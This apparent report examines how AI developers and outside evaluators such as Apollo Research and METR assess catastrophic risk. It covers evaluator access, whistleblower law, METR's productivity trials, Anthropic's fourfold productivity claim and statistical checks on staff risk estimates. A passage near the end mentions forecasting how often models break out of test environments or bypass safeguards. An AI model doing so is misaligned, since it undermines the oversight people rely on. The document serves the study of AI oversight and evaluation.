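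At OpenAI, a dispute over contact with outside evaluators preceded any agreement. In October, the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two men's account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who believe that account have reason to be careful in an interview.

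On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than Altman had promised.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can often verify a claim about a test, for example by finding the log, but it can't independently establish that an engineer privately puts a risk at 20%, because only the engineer knows. OpenAI can therefore keep such an estimate out of the public report by declining to attest to it, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. Letting assessors publish anonymous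 totals, such as "four of 15 interviewees put the risk above 10%", would protect trade secrets just as well.

None of these agreements gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

### Whistleblower protection

California and the European Union now protect some employees at AI companies who report dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The main US federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025.

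| | People protected | What they can report | Does it cover an honest risk estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Probably, if the estimate identifies such a danger |
| EU | Workers, contractors, shareholders and former staff, among others | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Only if it is evidence of a breach |
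| US federal bill | Employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Only if it concerns one of these |

California's law covers reports to a manager as well as to the authorities, so a biology specialist who writes "20%, because the model fixed the step that usually fails" on an internal form may be protected. A colleague who writes "3%, but I'm unsure" probably isn't, because that answer is hard to describe as a specific and substantial danger. Ordinary engineers who answer a staff survey may not be covered at all, since assessing safety risks isn't their job. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

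The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) addresses the problem more directly. It encourages developers to give risk assessors enough independence and the right incentives to assess risks without bias, and to use anonymous surveys to find out whether staff are comfortable raising concerns. But the code is a commitment by the companies that signed it, and an employee who suffers for an honest estimate may have no claim under it.

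Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that US employees of publicly traded companies are already protected if they report suspected shareholder fraud. Anthropic's staff could therefore have gained some protection when the company went public in November 2026, for example for reporting that it is misleading investors about risk. An honest disagreement over a probability would rarely amount to fraud.

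Even a broad law would miss many of the consequences that distort estimates. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". An employee would struggle to prove in court that a manager stopped inviting them to meetings because they gave a high estimate. Legal remedies are also slow. The government took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and another three years passed before he gave evidence in a deposition. No whistleblower law compensates employees whose shares lose value because the company followed their advice.

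### What separation costs

Outsiders usually know less about a model than staff do, but they can give better estimates even when they know much less. In the earlier example of employees with a shared stake, a single estimate had a typical error of five percentage points, and the average of ten was still off by 3.3. The average of ten unbiased outsiders with the same individual error would be off by only about 1.6 points. But this assumes that the outsiders' errors are independent. If the company withholds the same alarming test from all ten, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

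Evaluators need access as much as independence. METR could not verify Anthropic's figures for the computing power behind its models in 2025, and it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models for its 2026 assessment of research speed, according to Brinsa. An evaluator who works inside the company for years would learn more but might come to depend on colleagues' goodwill. Rotating evaluators limits that dependence but loses some of their knowledge.

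Independent review can also arrive too late to inform a release decision. METR began reviewing the Opus 4.6 research-risk assessment on March 6, 2026, after the model's release, and published its review in May, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its review of the August Risk Report appeared 16 weeks after July 15, the last day the report covered. The delay sometimes improves accuracy. In a separate review of Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not spent weeks in public use without major incidents. But such evidence requires exposing the public to the model, so it can't inform the original release decision. Embedded evaluators could work faster, but they can inform that decision only if they see the model before its release and the company waits for their answer.

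Fixed decision rules have a different weakness because the company that wrote them can change them. thezvi expects a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also points out that Anthropic's August report narrowed its definition of the danger from novel biological weapons, limiting it to models that can substitute for scarce human experts. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others.

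Even a numerical rule leaves room for interpretation, as the dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2 showed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and also thought the company had already crossed the research threshold. Separating estimators from deciders can't settle such a dispute unless somebody other than the decider also interprets the rule.

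Some flexibility is necessary. If a company could never relax a threshold, it would have a strong reason to set only weak ones, as thezvi acknowledges. A rule written two years ago may also delay a harmless model or fail to cover a danger nobody had imagined. A company can stay flexible without letting leaders change the rule to fit an estimate they dislike. Suppose it delays any model with an estimated risk of 3% or more, and the estimate for a new model is 4%. Leaders may raise the limit to 5%, but the new limit should apply only from the next model. If they want to release this one anyway, they should have to override the rule openly, as Griffin overrode his two senior officials, and publish the estimate, the dissents and their reasons under their own names.

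## Checking staff estimates against outcomes

Anyone can compare a company's published risk estimate with what happens next, but for catastrophes this usually teaches little, because none occurs. Staff also estimate how much AI speeds up their own work, which matters for the research threshold. Researchers have compared some of those estimates with recorded times.

### Felt speed and measured speed

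*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported how long each one took. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

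| | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed afterward that it had taken about 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so even at the low end, AI slowed them down when they thought it had sped them up.

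No release depended on the programmers' answers, so their error seems sincere. The outside experts were further off than the programmers, even though they weren't involved in the work and METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

The programmers were much better at judging which tasks would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't. They misjudged the difference AI made, perhaps because nobody does the same task both ways and compares. Many risk estimates need the same kind of comparison, such as how much further a novice would get with a model than without it.

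Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. The programmers knew their large, mature projects very well, so AI had less to add, and later models may help more.

### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original group now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new group took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates a poor guide to the true effect and thinks AI probably sped up work by more than this.

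The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One programmer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

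Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and that AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total time by 20%, from 10 hours to 8. If the programmer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps from the trial, the measured time falls by only 7%, from 7 hours to 6.5. The more useful AI becomes, the more of its effect a trial like this will miss. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules.

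### What 349 technical workers said

METR also went back to asking people, and in a survey published in May 2026 it questioned 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The two can differ a great deal. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a week, but the gain in value is small if the display hardly matters to the project.

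The median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the increase in value at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on which of METR's three questions was used. On one of those questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is for a month when METR's trial found a slowdown, although the trial involved different people and measured time instead of value.

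METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests that its staff, who know about the trial, may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or overcorrected. They may also do different work from other respondents, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, a developer could improve its staff's estimates with little effort by showing them how wrong similar estimates have been. But nobody measured the actual gains of METR's staff, so they may have overcorrected.

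METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. One other respondent seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

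Staff sometimes give lower estimates than those calculated from records of their work. In a separate study, METR collected 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its staff had used Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. METR divided that time by the time the staff spent, which gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. Several staff members also estimated their own savings, and each gave a lower figure than the calculated one. METR treats its calculation as a soft upper bound, partly because the language model's time estimates were usually longer than people's when METR compared them.

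### A fourfold gain at Anthropic

Anthropic reported a larger figure in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (The geometric mean of 2 and 8, for example, is the square root of their product, or 4.) According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people.

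Anthropic took the result seriously and said it matched the company's own experience of the model. But it estimated that the pace of overall AI progress had less than doubled, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger for progress to double.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what "four times" means, because the company published neither the question nor how long people spent on it. The figure might mean that staff would need four times as long to redo last week's work without AI, including some work they might not have done without it. Or it might mean something much stronger, that AI is worth as much to the company as having everyone think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast.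 Redwood Research's own rough guess for the second measure is 1.55, and it believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

It also disputes the step from productivity to progress. In its model, about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and a third from larger training runs. If L is how many times faster staff work, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, then

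rate of AI progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

With L at 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast. It becomes twice as fast when L reaches about 5.3, far below the roughly fortyfold gain that Anthropic's statement implies. The exponent is also a guess. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with L still at 4, these would make progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. The same survey answer could therefore put a model well below a threshold of 2 or just above it.

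Redwood Research would prefer that an outside organisation run such surveys the same way at every developer, and that it survey employees who understand the different measures rather than a random sample. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity about value instead of speed. Managers see more of the company's work, but a manager with shares and a product deadline may have more reason to distort the answer.

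Anthropic checked some of its staff's more dramatic claims. In the first weeks of internal use, staff said several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution proved real, but was smaller than they had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had focused on positive claims when choosing which to examine. If people's impressions contain random errors, the most impressive claims will tend to prove exaggerated when checked, even if claims are accurate on average. Anthropic would also have missed any contribution by the model that staff hadn't noticed. To measure the typical error, it could inspect a random sample of projects, including some in which nobody credited the model.

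### From speed to danger

These studies show that competent people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, even just after using it, but they don't show that staff understate danger. Someone who overestimates how much a model speeds up research will think it is closer to the research threshold, and so more dangerous, than it is. If the same mistake affected judgements about biology, staff would overestimate how much a model could help a novice.

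A company also can't use the trial to calculate a correction. The programmers felt about 1.25 times as fast but were actually about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 would give about 2.7, but the models, people and question were all different from those in the trial.

The evidence on speed is almost no help in judging whether staff distort their estimates to influence a release, because none of METR's participants could delay a product by answering honestly. An AI developer has to test for that distortion among its own staff.

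### Randomising the form or the stake

The random split between named and anonymous forms, described earlier, works only if enough people take part. How many depends on how large a difference the company wants to be able to detect. For a yes-or-no question, the usual formula for each half is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of staff who say "yes" on the two forms. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 15% say "yes" under their names and 30% anonymously, the company needs about 118 people in each half, or 236 in total.

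Anthropic has surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. A survey that split a group of that size between the two forms would detect the same gap only slightly more than half the time. With 16 people, eight on each form, the gap would have to be about 40 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

Asking for a percentage can reduce the number of staff needed. If named staff average 2%, anonymous staff average 4%, and individual answers typically fall about four points from their group's average, about 63 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A developer with fewer staff could repeat the comparison over several releases and pool the results, but it should randomly reassign the forms each time and account for the same people answering more than once.

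If the two forms give the same result, staff may be reporting what they believe. But they may also doubt that the anonymous form is really anonymous, or be adjusting their answers to protect the value of their shares.

To test whether shares affect the estimates, the company could randomly choose half of the staff and have an outsider keep their answers sealed until after the release decision. It would tell these staff in advance, so they would know that their answers couldn't delay the release, and the amount S that they lose for each unit of stated risk would fall to nearly zero. If they average 5% while the others average 2%, the shares are a likely cause of the difference. Leaders would have only half of the estimates when they decide, so a company might do this only for some releases, or only with general staff and not its few specialists. Motivated reasoning could still make the sealed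 answers too low.

### Comparing staff with informed outsiders

Companies can't randomly assign people to be employees or outsiders, so a gap between the two groups' estimates is harder to interpret. In METR's survey, for example, METR's own staff gave the lowest figures, and there are four plausible reasons why. The comparison is more useful if both groups have the same test results and the same amount of time with the model, and if some of their answers can later be checked.

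The company shouldn't assume that the outsiders are right, because in METR's trial the paid experts' estimates were further from the truth than the programmers'. Agreement between outsiders and staff isn't proof either. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 based on other evidence. That supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that a similar survey would be right about the next model.

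### Keeping a record

A developer can also record its staff's estimates before a release and score them later. The record should contain each question's exact wording, the deadline for settling it, the safeguards it assumes and every person's estimate. An outsider should keep a copy so that nobody can edit the figures afterwards. The developer should then score every question, including those with embarrassing results, because scoring only the successes would make any forecaster look good.

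Suppose that over several releases staff give a 10% chance to each of 50 events, such as outside testers defeating a particular safeguard within a month. About five should happen. If ten happen, the estimates were probably too low, because calibrated staff would see ten or more only about 2% of the time. But even if the true chance of each event is 20%, fewer than ten will happen 44% of the time, so a check based on 50 events could easily miss the error. These figures also assume that the events are independent, and one flaw shared by several models could produce ten failures at once.

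METR wants to survey the same people again and compare the gains they predicted with the gains they later report. That would discourage careless forecasts, but both figures are self-reports, so someone who always overestimates AI's help by the same proportion would look consistent.

### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

Scoring works much less well for the rare harms that matter most. The table shows how often a developer would see no catastrophe if each release carried the same independent risk.

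| Risk per release | No catastrophe in 20 releases | No catastrophe in 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |

A company that has made 20 releases without a catastrophe has only weak evidence that the risk was 1% each time and not 5%. If its leaders had thought both figures equally likely, they should now put the chance that the lower figure is right at about 70%. They would need about 70 releases in total without a catastrophe to reach 95%. Twenty such releases are almost useless for distinguishing a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, because that record is likely at either level.

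A single catastrophe in 20 releases wouldn't establish whether the risk per release was 1% or 5%. The chance of exactly one is 17% if the risk is 1% and 38% if it is 5%, so the result favours the higher figure by little more than two to one. Real records are even less informative, since each model differs from the last. Twenty safe releases of weaker models provide little evidence about the safety of a model that can do something none of them could.

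Forecasts of warning signs are easier to score than forecasts of disasters, because warning signs are more common. NASA had found O-ring damage on several shuttle flights before it lost Challenger. A developer could forecast how often its models will break out of a test environment or bypass a safeguard, then compare the forecast with the number of incidents. But someone still has to judge how many such incidents correspond to one catastrophe, and that judgement can't be checked by counting incidents.

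Tracking how estimates change over time is another way to check them without waiting for a disaster. Suppose staff put a risk at 2% just before a round of outside tests. They might expect a 90% chance that reassuring results will lower the estimate to 1% and a 10% chance that alarming results will raise it to 11%. The weighted average of those two estimates must be 2% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%) if the first estimate honestly reflects what staff expect. If a company's estimates across many models average 2% before such tests and 4% afterwards, its first estimates were probably too low.

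Comparing staff's earlier and later risk estimates reveals only mistakes that later evidence corrects. If staff lower both estimates by three points to protect the value of their shares, the average won't change between them.

Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low" in June 2026 and "low" in its September card. Even an honest assessor would raise an estimate after bad news, so this increase alone doesn't show that the June rating was a mistake. A long series of revisions in the same direction would be stronger evidence, but to measure it, Anthropic would have to record a probability each time.
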